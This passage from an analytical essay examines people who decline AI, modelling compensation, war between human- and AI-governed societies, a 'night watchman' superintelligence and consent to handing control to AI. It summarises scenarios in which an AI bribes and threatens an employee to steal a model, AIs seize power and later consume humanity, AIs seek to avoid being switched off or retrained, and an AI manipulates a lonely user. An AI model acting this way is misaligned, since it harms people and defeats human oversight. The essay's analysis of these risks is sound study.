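People who decline can support one another, but they may need many others to decline too. *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) studied Australia's social media ban for teenagers. Teenagers said they would stop using social media only if about two-thirds of their peers did. Far fewer than that were complying, and teenagers saw those who did as less popular. If adults feel the same about AI, a few holdouts in each town will find it hard to persist, while a village where most people decline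 could keep its way of life much longer.

### What happened to people without cars

No American law required anyone to buy a car, yet the share of US households without one fell from 20 per cent in 1960 to 10 per cent in 2015, according to SSTI's *Study* (2019). Transfers Magazine's *The Necessity of Cars* reports that the poverty rate among households without a vehicle rose from 42 to 44 per cent between 1960 and 2014, while the national rate fell from 24 to 14 per cent.

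As more people drove, shops and employers moved further apart, and buses, bicycles and walking became less useful. Not driving remained legal but became expensive. Households without cars were increasingly the poorest, but this was partly because almost everyone who could afford a car bought one. So the figures alone don't show that lacking a car made anyone poor.

New York helps separate the two explanations. Builders never adapted most of the city to cars, and King, Smart and Manville found that people there without cars did not fall behind. This suggests that what happens to holdouts depends heavily on whether the old way of doing things remains available, though it isn't proof, because many people in Manhattan who go without a car could afford one.

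When a bank closes its counters or a hospital takes bookings only from AI assistants, life gets harder for people who decline AI, as it did for people without cars when shops moved to distant shopping centres. A town that keeps the counters open is more like Manhattan, where people can manage without a car. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because drivers still needed other people's labour. A man without a car could get a factory job if he could reach the factory, but an AI economy might have no job for him even if he could get there.

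### Paying people who decline

In the 100-person model with c at 0.05, compensating a lone holdout is easy. She loses 4.95 points, which the other 99 people can cover by paying 0.05 each. A more general rule would make each person who hands over control pay for the harm to everyone else, which is 99c. When c is 0.05, that person pays 4.95 and keeps 5.05 of the 10 points gained. When c is 0.2, the payment would be 19.8, nearly twice the gain, so the person would rather not hand over control. The rule allows handovers whose gains exceed the harm they cause and prevents the trap.

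No court could work out the real value of c for each person, so governments would have to use a cruder method. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says that governments could easily tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to humans. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, and argues that it should take effect before governments lose their reason to care about citizens.

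The timing matters because a payment is safe only while the recipients can defend it. Kulveit and his co-authors object that if the state pays everyone's income, people depend on its goodwill just when it has stopped depending on them. Oil states are a rough test of this objection. Saudi Arabia and Oman support it, because many of their citizens live comfortably under monarchs they can't vote out. (*Position* wrongly claims that most people in both countries live in abject poverty.) Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remained one. Strong institutions may therefore protect a payment if they exist before the money arrives.

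A government could also reserve some work for humans, perhaps in teaching, nursing or the courts. People who decline would then earn wages instead of receiving an allowance, and they would keep some bargaining power, since teachers could still close a school by striking. But people who prefer an AI teacher would have to pay for a human one or go without, so the policy would restrict their choice to protect the choice of those who decline. It also wouldn't help people who decline but want to work in a profession that isn't reserved, such as accountancy.

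Money can't make up for every loss, since people can be rich and still be disempowered. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a milder form of disempowerment, which they call relative, in which people keep their wealth but have a shrinking share of economic power. A holdout who wants a quiet life and a good pension may not mind this, but a larger pension wouldn't satisfy someone who declined because she wants people to go on running their own affairs.

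### How to tell whether people can still decline

Counting the people who decline AI isn't enough to tell whether others were free to do the same. If only 3 per cent of a country declines, the other 97 per cent may love AI or may have had no real alternative. Satisfaction surveys can also mislead, because someone who grew up with an AI making most of her decisions may not miss a freedom she never had. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural change is hard to notice because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it.

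A better measure is what Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues call non-user utility, meaning how well off a person is without the product, given how many others use it. Economists usually assume that this stays the same as a product spreads. Written as u(0, X), where 0 means that the person doesn't use AI and X is the share of others who do, the comparison that matters is

u(0, X) − u(0, 0)

People can still decline without loss if this stays near zero or above as X rises. If it falls steadily, other people's choices are making them worse off. The comparison is with the holdout's own life before AI spread, so her neighbours becoming richer than she is doesn't count against a handover.

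Researchers could estimate how well people who decline AI keep their way of life by comparing similar people who decline it in towns that adopt it early and towns that adopt it late, much as Gong and colleagues compared branches. They would need to track the same people over time to avoid the problem with the car figures, where the people left without cars were the poorest. They could usefully measure income after rent, the share of local jobs open to someone without AI, and how long it takes to see a doctor or open a bank account.

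Influence needs to be measured separately. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest tracking AI's share of national output and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Those figures describe humans in general, so a country could do well on them while ignoring its holdouts. A more direct test is to have people with and without AI file matching complaints or planning objections, and count how often officials change a decision in response. If officials almost never do so for holdouts, then holdouts have lost their influence, even if they have kept their incomes and standard of living.

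## Whether two societies could coexist

People who can't keep their way of life among neighbours who use AI might still keep it in a country of their own. They could run their banks, schools and hospitals without AI, and no local employer would replace workers with AI. But their safety would depend on the AI-governed country next door.

### Growth at different speeds

Suppose a human-governed society and an AI-governed one start with equal output and grow at the same rates as the human-run and AI-run firms in the earlier example, 2 and 10 per cent a year. After 50 years the human side produces 2.7 times as much as it did at the start, and the AI side 117 times as much. The human side's share of their combined output is

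1.02⁵⁰ ÷ (1.02⁵⁰ + 1.10⁵⁰) ≈ 0.02

If an AI society kept growing faster than a human one, the human share of the total could fall from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. How long the gap in growth rates lasts matters more than how wide it is. Even if the AI society grew by only 5 per cent a year, the human share would reach 2 per cent after about 130 years.

But a society's power doesn't depend only on its output. South Korea produces roughly 60 times as much as North Korea, but it can't dictate terms to the North because the North could do terrible damage before losing a war. A small country is fairly safe if it can do enough damage to deter an attacker, and the amount it needs doesn't rise with the attacker's income. A human society with 2 per cent of world output and reliable nuclear weapons might be about as safe as one with half of world output.

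That protection would last only until the AI side learned to overcome it. A society of superintelligences would probably be good at tracking submarines and shooting down missiles, so military power could shift much faster than output. If the AI side learned to do this in the eighth year, the human side would be at its mercy while still producing about 35 per cent of total output. The human side could put AI in charge of its defences, but handing over its army is one of the things it left to avoid.

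### Why the weaker side might attack first

A society that expects to fall behind has a reason to fight early, even if nobody in either society wants a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments fight when war is destructive and there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer. One of his explanations is the commitment problem, in which a side can't bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later be able to break. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced many such failures to large and rapid shifts in power.

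Suppose the two societies will have to divide resources worth 100 some years from now. If they go to war, each side loses 10 and the winner takes everything. The human side would win with probability 0.5 if it fought now, but only 0.05 if it fought later. Its expected payoff from fighting now is therefore 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

If war is delayed, the AI side will have a 95% chance of winning a prize worth 100, with losses of 10 from the fighting, so it can expect 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 from a war. It will therefore concede at most 15 to avoid one. The AI side may sincerely promise an equal split today, but the human side knows that the AI side will later expect more from fighting than from keeping that promise.

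| | Human side | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 40 | 40 |
| War later | −5 | 85 |
| Peace later, with nobody to enforce a bargain | 15 at most | 85 at least |
| An equal split that somebody enforces | 50 | 50 |

So the human side attacks, and both sides end up with 40 when they could have had 50.

A guarantor, an authority strong enough to enforce the terms on both sides, removes this motive. If it can secure 50 for the human side, that side has no reason to attack now for 40. The guarantor also has to restrain the AI side later, when that side could gain 35 by breaking the agreement. It could do so by helping to defend the human side, provided its help cut the AI side's chance of winning from 0.95 to below 0.6, where attacking would yield less than the 50 the AI side gets by keeping the agreement (0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50). The guarantor doesn't have to be invincible, but it has to keep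 pace with the AI side as that side grows every year.

The human side's motive to attack now can also disappear without a guarantor. If war cost each side 25, fighting now would be worth only 25 to the human side, while the AI side would later concede up to 30 to avoid a war. The human side might have to bargain hard to get that much, but it would have some reason to wait. A slower shift in power also helps. With war costs at the original 10, the human side has no clear reason to attack if its later chance of winning stays at 0.3 or above. The AI side could therefore make peace safer by capping its military strength, as long as inspectors could check the cap.

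This model assumes both sides know their chances. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the same bargaining model to AI and humanity, and expects both information failures and commitment problems to be especially likely. People find it hard to measure what an AI can do or to interpret how it works, and AIs and humans may analyse the same information differently. Suppose the human side thinks its chance of winning is 0.5, while the AI side thinks the human side's chance is 0.1. The human side demands at least 40, but the AI side expects 80 from a war and so offers at most 20. No division satisfies both sides, so they could go to war even if the balance of power never changed.

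A split might be less likely to lead to war than a plain contest between AIs and humans, because millions of people would live on the AI side, many of them with relatives across the border. They would presumably want peace, but they would have handed over the power to insist on it.

### Failure without an invasion

The human-governed society could also lose much of its population. Between 1949 and 1961 close to 3 million people, about 15 per cent of the population, left East Germany for the West, and many of them were young and well trained. The government stopped the exodus by building the Berlin Wall. If a human-governed society lost 2 per cent of its people each year and births only matched deaths, it would shrink by half in about 35 years. Its leaders would want to close the border long before that. If they did, everyone inside would have to live under human rule, including those who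 wanted to leave.

Children make this worse because they never chose a side. An eighteen-year-old woman on the human side may learn that hospitals across the border could give her another fifty healthy years. If her government won't let her leave, the AI side could call her a captive and claim a right to rescue her, a claim governments have often made before invading a neighbour. A boy raised on the AI side might also want to leave, and find that his schooling hadn't prepared him to do anything without AI.

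Technology on either side could kill people on both. The human side might secretly build its own superintelligence to catch up, and the AI side might release an engineered organism by mistake. Each side would want to inspect the other's laboratories but would also have secrets to keep from the other's inspectors.

Land and energy could run short even if everyone meant well. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the AI side started with half of humanity's present use and its demand grew by 10 per cent a year, it would need all that sunlight in just under a century, and the waste heat would make the planet unlivable well before then. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story in which solar panels cover farmland in region after region because they pay better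 than growing food, and people starve without anyone intending it. A border with secure land rights would keep the panels off the human side's fields, but it wouldn't keep out heat or pollution.

The human-run society might also hand control to AI. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has observed that organisations end up speeding the arrival of advanced AI and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goal. A government that feared its stronger neighbour would face the same pressure, since every ministry it turned over to AI would help it keep up. Eventually AI would govern both societies, though one would still have human ministers.

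### Predictions of war and extinction

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected a war to start before anyone had built a superintelligence. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects vastly cleverer than people. Cosmists want to build them, Terrans think the risk of extinction is too great, and Cyborgists want to turn themselves into artilects. De Garis predicted that the Terrans would strike first, because they could not win once artilects existed, and that the war would kill billions of people later this century.

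His account of the motive is sound, and it is another example of the commitment problem. His estimate of the death toll is much more doubtful, because he reached it largely by extending the trend of past wars fought with ever deadlier weapons, and the nuclear powers have so far avoided a war on that scale. His Terrans want nobody to build artilects, so they would go to war to prevent a two-world split.

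The Critch and Tsimerman story that comes closest to a divided world begins with a rule much like personal choice. A strong taboo forbids general AI systems from affecting anyone who hasn't agreed beforehand. Companies therefore run these systems in closed facilities, and only people who consent may enter or communicate with them. The systems still change the outside world through human employees who carry out their instructions, and the companies that the systems lead flourish.

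Then a social media company's AI, which the taboo doesn't cover, bribes and frightens an employee into stealing a copy of a general system. The two AIs announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few per cent but less than half of humanity accept them as the new government, and a global war breaks out between those people and everyone else. The side with AI wins. The survivors live pleasantly until the AIs have built an economy that doesn't need humans. The AIs then use the living world, including people, as raw material.

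Critch and Tsimerman present this as a danger to avoid, without claiming it is likely. In their scenario, society divides after a seizure of power, whereas a negotiated split would start with a treaty. But the consent rule could fail the same way under a treaty, because it covers what AIs do to people directly and misses what they do through other people. People who accept AI rule die along with the holdouts in the scenario, so they need a guarantee as much as anyone.

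Humans might disappear without any such war. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants many hopeful assumptions. AIs turn out to be somewhat kind, defences stop most disasters, something like property rights exists, and the AI economy leaves the Earth alone as a protected zone. The essay still guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years, and its author thinks 80 is unrealistically long. The argument is roughly this:

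1. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
2. At least one line of them will try to grab as many resources as it can.
3. No single authority or coalition is in a position to stop it.
4. When the solar system's unclaimed resources run out, the grabbing lines will hold most of what there is, and they will take the rest from slower and weaker beings.

If such lines begin with 1 per cent of the AI economy and grow by 20 per cent a year while the rest grows by 10 per cent, they will own half of it after about 53 years. Digital minds might also go through many generations in the time it takes a human child to grow up, so kindness in the first generation doesn't guarantee kindness in the hundredth. The author describes playing a computer game in which the only oil he could find lay under a colony of native creatures. He left them alone and searched elsewhere, but he felt how convenient it would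 be if they weren't there.

AIs that still cared about humans might foresee all this and agree to prevent it. The essay accepts they probably would try, but says they would have to act while still dominant and would need a permanent safeguard with almost godlike power. One commenter replied that he had seen no plausible account of how such a safeguard would avoid a bad future either. He compared its planners to someone in 1712 looking at the first industrial steam engines and trying to make sure everything they led to went well.

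The essay's figure of 10 to 80 years is an admitted guess. The argument behind it is stronger, but it depends on the third step, which would be false if there were a guarantor. The reasoning therefore supports setting up a guarantor early more than it supports ruling out any split.

Torres (2026) argues in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that people who hope for an AI utopia have also neglected the transition. The essay responds to *AI 2040*, a plan in which humanity willingly gives all power to virtuous superintelligences. Torres presents the essay as a hypothesis about what might happen, and advocates only debate and persuasion. Torres writes that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want superintelligence to take over. This is an exaggeration, since a large minority in the Blue Rose survey of Americans didn't reject living in such a world. But billions of people probably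 would object, and a plan that depends on their agreement needs to cover what happens if they refuse. Splitting into two societies would partly address this objection, because people who object would keep their own government, but it wouldn't help those who would feel threatened by an AI government anywhere.

### Trade, law and distance

Trade gives the stronger side a reason to keep the peace. In the bargaining example, the AI side could later gain 35 by breaking an equal split. Suppose trade with the human side is worth 5 a year to the AI side, a war would end that trade for good, and the AI side discounts future gains at 10 per cent a year. The trade is then worth 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 in total, which is more than 35, so the AI side does better by keeping the peace. If the trade were worth only 2 a year, the total would be 20, and the AI side would do better by attacking.

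Economists have reason to expect some trade even between very unequal partners. If AIs are better than people at everything, both still gain from trade when people do the work at which they are least far behind. But this shows only that trading is better than not trading. A very advanced society might gain more by taking the land people live on than by buying from them. In another of their scenarios, Critch and Tsimerman describe countries whose robots make them so self-sufficient that each comes to treat the others as expendable.

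Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose building trust through trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), they argue that AIs and humans now face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. An AI with goals of its own knows that people may switch it off or retrain it, and it has no legal way to protect itself. Salib and Goldstein would let such AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. Both sides could then start with small deals and move on to larger ones, and each would have more to lose by ending the relationship. They think these rights would do more for human safety than rights that only protect an AI's welfare, because trade gives both sides something to gain from peace.

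Shared law is promising for the early years, while AIs still need things that people own or make. It becomes less reliable once they don't, for the reason the trade figures show. Somebody would also have to make the AI side obey a court when it lost a case. Shared law might still help if the AI side contained many AIs of unequal strength. The weaker ones would have good reason to worry if the stronger ones seized human property, since the same courts would protect their own property. A single AI running the whole society would have no such worry.

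Distance might do more than law to help the two societies coexist. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, asks why a superintelligence in conflict with humans would stay on Earth when there is so much matter and energy elsewhere. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI society in space would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet to humans.

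An AI society that moved to space would still have to start on Earth and build its first mines and rockets there, when the human society had most reason to fear being left behind. Once in space, it could block the Earth's sunlight or drop rocks on its cities. The move would therefore give it less reason to attack but more ability to do so. The two societies could also still end up competing for energy. If a society already used as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, and its use kept growing by 10 per cent a year, it would need the Sun's entire output about 230 years later. Even then, it would give up very little by leaving the Earth alone, but it would do so only if it wanted to.

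### A night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives the most detailed design for a guarantor. It proposes that the leading powers jointly build an aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) much like Alexander's Night Watchman. The main concern is a race between the United States and China, in which the country that is behind might start a war before its rival gains a decisive advantage.

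The watchman would stop countries from invading one another and prevent large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary crime to national governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion couldn't succeed, and if Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. It would watch the world closely enough to catch such threats, and would either prevent the training of rival superintelligences or audit them. It would keep improving itself and raise the level it considered safe, so that it didn't hold everyone else's AI back forever.

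It would also stop anyone from claiming large parts of space too early. The author imagines a treaty from 1700 in which England gives Canada to the other powers and receives the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody would honour it today, because those governments didn't speak for later generations and had no idea what they were giving away.

The powers would first agree on a written list of the watchman's duties, then inspect its training closely enough to be sure nobody had added a secret instruction. A panel of people or AIs could settle unclear cases. A consensus of the major powers could change the watchman's duties or retire it. If the United States and China couldn't trust one system, each might build its own. The Chinese watchman would then oversee America and its allies, while the American one would oversee everybody else.

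With substantial changes, this design could protect a two-world split, and it would supply the enforcement that the bargaining example lacks. The changes are needed because the design favours the powerful. For unclear cases, the author suggests telling the watchman to follow the result of a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power. After 50 years of unequal growth, that might give the human side 2 per cent of the weight. The same decline could also remove it from the major powers whose consent any amendment needs. The author also accepts that China might join only if the watchman would allow an invasion of Taiwan. Holdouts could easily end up in Taiwan's position, so the founding terms would have to protect them however weak they later became.

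Keeping the peace also leaves other dangers. One commenter pointed out that people could still lose their influence gradually or be manipulated by AI-made propaganda, and that a watchman that policed propaganda would have to decide what counted as legitimate persuasion. Another asked what each side would be left with if negotiations failed and war were impossible. On Earth, each side could keep what it already owned, but nobody owns anything in space yet, so the founders would have to settle some of the hardest questions at the start.

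Installing the watchman would itself be dangerous. *The Singleton Paradox* uses "singleton" to mean an AI that makes the central decisions for whole organisations or societies. Such an AI might free the world from war, or might set off a catastrophic war between those who have one and those who are trying to build one. If one country built a watchman alone, its rivals would see it as a bid for world domination.

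### Whether a peacekeeper is a ruler

A guarantor able to hold back an AI society would be the strongest power in the world. If it were an AI, installing it would hand over control on everyone's behalf, and supporters of individual choice would have to do this before anyone could choose for themselves.

The usual reply is that a watchman with a narrow job wouldn't be a government. If it did only what its founders intended, the human society would still set its own taxes, run its schools and courts, and elect whomever it liked. Humans would lose the power to invade their neighbours and to build a rival superintelligence, and would have to let the watchman monitor their laboratories. Most people already live in countries that couldn't stop a nuclear power from destroying them, and they don't think of that power as their government.

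The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom explains why some people would reject this reply. In his view, a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. A watchman that never exceeded its mandate would be like the kind master if nobody could stop it from doing so, whereas nuclear powers at least keep one another in check.

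The watchman's job might not stay narrow either. To prevent dangerous technology, it has to decide which research is dangerous. Under the proposal, it would also have to prevent extortion in negotiations and the permanent entrenchment of authoritarian rule, which involves judging how countries treat one another and govern themselves. A watchman for two separate societies should probably do less, perhaps only stop attacks, inspect the most dangerous laboratories and keep the border open to people who want to leave.

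With a mandate like that, the reply works for someone who doesn't want AI to run her town, because humans would still run it. Someone who objects to any AI having the final say over force would need human guarantors instead, but judging by the growth figures, they would soon be too weak for the job unless they relied on AI themselves. Having two watchmen, one answering to each side, would avoid giving a single AI power over both, but the human side would still depend on an AI for its safety, and a conflict between the watchmen could be worse than the war they were meant to prevent.

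### The Amish, Hong Kong and the Sioux

The Amish, Christians who refuse many modern technologies, are the most encouraging precedent for coexistence. They numbered about 178,000 in North America in 2000 and about 400,000 in 2024, and roughly 85 per cent of their children join the church as adults. About one American in 850 is Amish. The United States has given them important legal exemptions. In 1965 Congress let self-employed Amish opt out of Social Security, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade.

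The Amish grow because they have large families. With six children per couple and 85 per cent of them staying, each generation is about 2.5 times the size of the last. At the same retention rate, a community with two children per couple would shrink to about half its size in four generations. A human-governed society with ordinary birth rates would therefore need to keep almost everyone to avoid shrinking, even though its rival might offer much longer lives. It is also hard to treat the 85 per cent figure as a measure of free choice, since Amish children leave school early and the church may shun baptised members who leave.

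The Amish aren't a separate society in the sense a split requires, either. American soldiers defend them, although the Amish refuse to fight, and American courts protect their farms. They can also vote, and the majority that tolerates them is human. Their history is good evidence that a small group can keep its way of life for centuries inside a friendly state, but the human side of a split couldn't assume its host would be friendly.

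In a 1984 treaty, China promised Britain that Hong Kong's capitalist system and way of life would stay unchanged for 50 years after the 1997 handover. In 2020, 23 years into that period, Beijing imposed a national security law that made much political opposition a crime. The next year it changed the elections so that voters directly chose only 20 of the legislature's 90 members. Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent of the size of mainland China's in 1997 and little more than 2 per cent by 2020.

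These figures resemble the growth example, but they don't prove that China broke its promise because of Hong Kong's relative decline. China could have taken Hong Kong by force at any time, and huge protests in 2019 gave it a more immediate reason to act. Hong Kong was also part of China, had no army of its own, and bought most of its fresh water from the mainland. An independent human society would start from a much stronger position. Hong Kong still has its own currency, low taxes and commercial courts, which are useful to Beijing. An AI society might likewise respect the human side's property for much longer than its political independence. Britain was too weak to enforce the treaty, but it still gave some Hong Kong residents a way out by opening a visa route in 2021, which well over 100,000 people have used.

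The United States ratified about 370 treaties with Native American nations before Congress stopped making them in 1871. One of these, signed at Fort Laramie in 1868, reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and the United States took the hills in 1877. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break treaties with Native nations on its own authority, so a treaty could not bind later Congresses. Between 1887 and 1934, Native-held land fell from 138 million acres to 48 million. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* notes that America became somewhat more generous only when its control was secure from coast to coast, and that even then the land it gave back wasn't particularly good.

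In the United States, settlers wanted the land where Native peoples lived, and often moved in before the government had decided anything. New diseases had already killed a large part of the Native population. Humans might fare better with AIs, because AIs could find most of what they need elsewhere and humans could negotiate while they were still strong. But it would be unwise to rely on a promise that only the stronger side could enforce. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $106 million for the Black Hills. They refused the money, which has since grown to more than $1 billion, because they want the land back.

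## Whether consent to a handover can be valid

A signature doesn't always amount to valid consent. Courts set aside contracts that people sign at gunpoint, and a surgeon commits a crime by removing a kidney from a woman who thought she was agreeing to a blood test. Suppose a split between two societies lasted, and everyone on the AI-governed side had signed a form to get there. The forms alone wouldn't show that nobody had wronged these people, though supporters of personal choice would cite them as evidence.

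Doctors and lawyers usually treat consent as valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, knows what she is agreeing to, and is free from coercion and manipulation. Often she must also be able to withdraw. American judges included versions of all four conditions in the Nuremberg Code in 1947, as part of their judgment against Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners.

### The retired teacher signs

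Suppose the retired teacher wants an AI to run everything that is hers for the rest of her life, including her medical treatment, her choice of home and her vote as well as her savings.

A person who agrees to hand control to an AI almost certainly has the capacity to do so. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, an adult has capacity if she can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate her choice. An unwise choice doesn't prove that she lacks capacity, and neither does an AI's better judgement. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines a benevolent AI putting humanity under a conservatorship. In the United States, this is an arrangement in which a court appoints someone to run the affairs of an adult who can't run them herself. But the court is supposed to ask whether the adult meets a minimum standard,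 not whether someone else would decide better. A patient may refuse an operation, for example, even though the surgeon knows far more than she does.

A person who hands control to an AI has much poorer information than a surgical patient. She can read what the AI may do with her money today, but nobody can tell her how it will act in fifteen years, in circumstances no one has foreseen. The patient doesn't follow every step of her operation, but surgeons can give her the odds because they have done it thousands of times.

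Coercion is easy to rule out if it means only threats, but harder if it also includes the pressure on someone who would lose her job without an AI. Manipulation is hard to detect however it is defined. An AI would manipulate the teacher if it won her agreement by bypassing her judgement, for example by exploiting her loneliness after her husband's death, and she might never notice.

A full handover is meant to be irreversible, so it fails the condition that consent can be withdrawn. Valid consent doesn't always require this, since people can validly consent to donating a kidney they can't get back. But a kidney donor keeps as much say over her life as she had before, whereas the teacher would be giving that up. If she could still take everything back in practice, she would only have delegated control. She could settle for something in between, such as an AI that returns control a year after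 she asks for it.

### Whether people can give away their freedom

Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery follows from his reason for leaving adults free to choose. A woman who sells herself gives up all her later freedom, and that freedom was the reason for letting her choose.

Nozick disagreed, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a free system would let people sell themselves. His view has some logic, because it seems odd that my life can belong to me if I can't sell it or give it away. But a court that enforced such a contract in its twentieth year would be using force against a woman begging for release, on the authority of her younger self, who couldn't have known what those years would be like.

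Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), made a similar argument about whole peoples. He thought it absurd for a will to bind itself for the future, and held that a people that promises simply to obey stops being a people. A ruler's orders can count as the people's will only while the people are free to oppose them and don't. He thought a people could employ and dismiss a government, so he might have tolerated an AI that carried out the laws, but he wouldn't have let one make them. He didn't even accept elected lawmakers, and said that the English were free only while they were choosing a parliament. Few people now share his view of parliaments, but someone who rejects it can still agree that a people can't promise away its power to object.

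Pettit thinks a slave with a kind master is unfree, and that consent at the outset doesn't change this. His test is whether people can go on contesting the power that someone holds over them. He doesn't object to restraints that people control themselves. In one of his examples, a man gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. The friend may refuse him a drink tonight, but is following the man's own instructions, and the man can have his key back tomorrow. An AI would be like this friend if it really did return control to the teacher after a year's notice.

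Krook goes further than Pettit and argues that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. He recalls that defenders of American slavery described the slaves as happy, and answers them by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's testimony is a good reason to distrust rulers who report that their subjects are content. It doesn't show, as Krook seems to think it does, that nobody could be happy under a benevolent AI. Pettit's argument is stronger because it works even if everyone is happy.

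### Soldiers, spouses and nuns

People bind themselves for years or for life, and most of us think they can do so validly. A recruit who signs up for four years may go to prison if she leaves after two, and her officers can order her to risk her life. Spouses promise to stay together until one of them dies. A Catholic nun vows lifelong obedience to her superiors. If these promises are valid, it is hard to see why a promise to follow a wise AI would be invalid merely because it was meant to last.

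People who make these promises keep more freedom and legal protection than the words suggest. The recruit's contract has an end date, and a court can punish an officer who abuses her. Nearly every country allows divorce. Under the Church's law, a nun spends at least a year as a novice and normally at least three more under temporary vows before she takes permanent ones, and the Church can release her even from those. If she walks out, the police will not bring her back. These examples support long and even strict commitments, but they give much less support to a commitment that nobody, inside or outside it, could ever end.

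A revocable arrangement, then, isn't slavery, and most of the objections don't apply to it. The table shows roughly how broadly each argument applies.

| Arrangement | Mill on slavery contracts | Rousseau on sovereignty | Pettit on domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI runs a woman's savings and she can dismiss it | No | No | No |
| She gives an AI control of her savings for good | No, since her other choices remain | No | Yes, if she depends on it for her income |
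| She gives an AI every private decision for good | Yes | No, though he rejected slavery contracts too | Yes |
| Voters let an AI make their laws and can dismiss it | No | Yes | No, if the dismissal would work |
| A majority installs an AI ruler for good | Only if it also runs people's private lives | Yes | Yes |

### Choosing a life one can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul begins *Transformative Experience* (2014) with a person who has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends have done it, and they tell her it's wonderful but that she can't understand until she tries it. People normally choose between options by imagining how good each outcome would be for them and judging how likely it is. She can't do that here, because she has no idea what being a vampire is like. The change would also alter what she wants. She may find blood disgusting now and love it afterwards, and it isn't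 clear which preference should decide her choice.

Paul thinks that real choices, such as having a first child, have the same structure. Letting an AI run nearly everything probably does too. The teacher doesn't know what it would be like to wake up with nothing left to decide, and after ten years she might no longer want to decide anything. Letting an AI run only her savings is probably different, since most people know what it is like to have an adviser.

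The common reply that people can ask those who have already made the change is weaker for a handover than for parenthood. Prospective parents talk to parents, and that seems sensible even if they can't feel what parents feel. But the first people to accept a handover would have nobody to ask, and later ones would be asking people whose reading, friends and habits an AI had been choosing for years. Those people might well say they were delighted whether or not their lives had improved. Someone who had left after several years would be a much better witness, but if nobody can leave, there can be no such witnesses.

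Paul's own suggestion is to ask whether one wants to discover the new life for its own sake, whatever it turns out to be like. A curious woman could reasonably say yes, but saying yes is easier when she can come back from the discovery. Her curiosity also would not help her judge factual risks, such as whether the AI is secretly pursuing some other goal.

The teacher may also have to rely on the AI for the facts she needs to decide whether to trust it, because the best-informed adviser she can reach is probably the system itself or another built on the same model. A patient who distrusts a surgeon can get a second opinion from one who earns nothing from the operation. A human friend could advise the teacher without a conflict of interest, but would understand the AI little better than she does.

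### How far an AI can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

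The debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised almost 15 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for that charity.

The AI seems to have won because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and that participants could hardly tell them apart. This matters for the information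 condition because a person who asks an AI about a handover may feel well informed even if much of what it said was false.

When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A person who signed something irreversible on the day of the conversation could therefore find within a year that she had mostly lost the opinion that made her sign, which is a reason to make her wait.

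None of this shows that an AI could talk people into giving up control of their lives. The participants had at most a pound at stake, and most people would presumably resist harder if they stood to lose everything. The AIs in the experiments were told to persuade strangers, on subjects other than the AIs' own power. The teacher might have talked to her AI every day for ten years, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. Her AI might also be honest and not have tried to persuade her.

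### What people already let an AI decide

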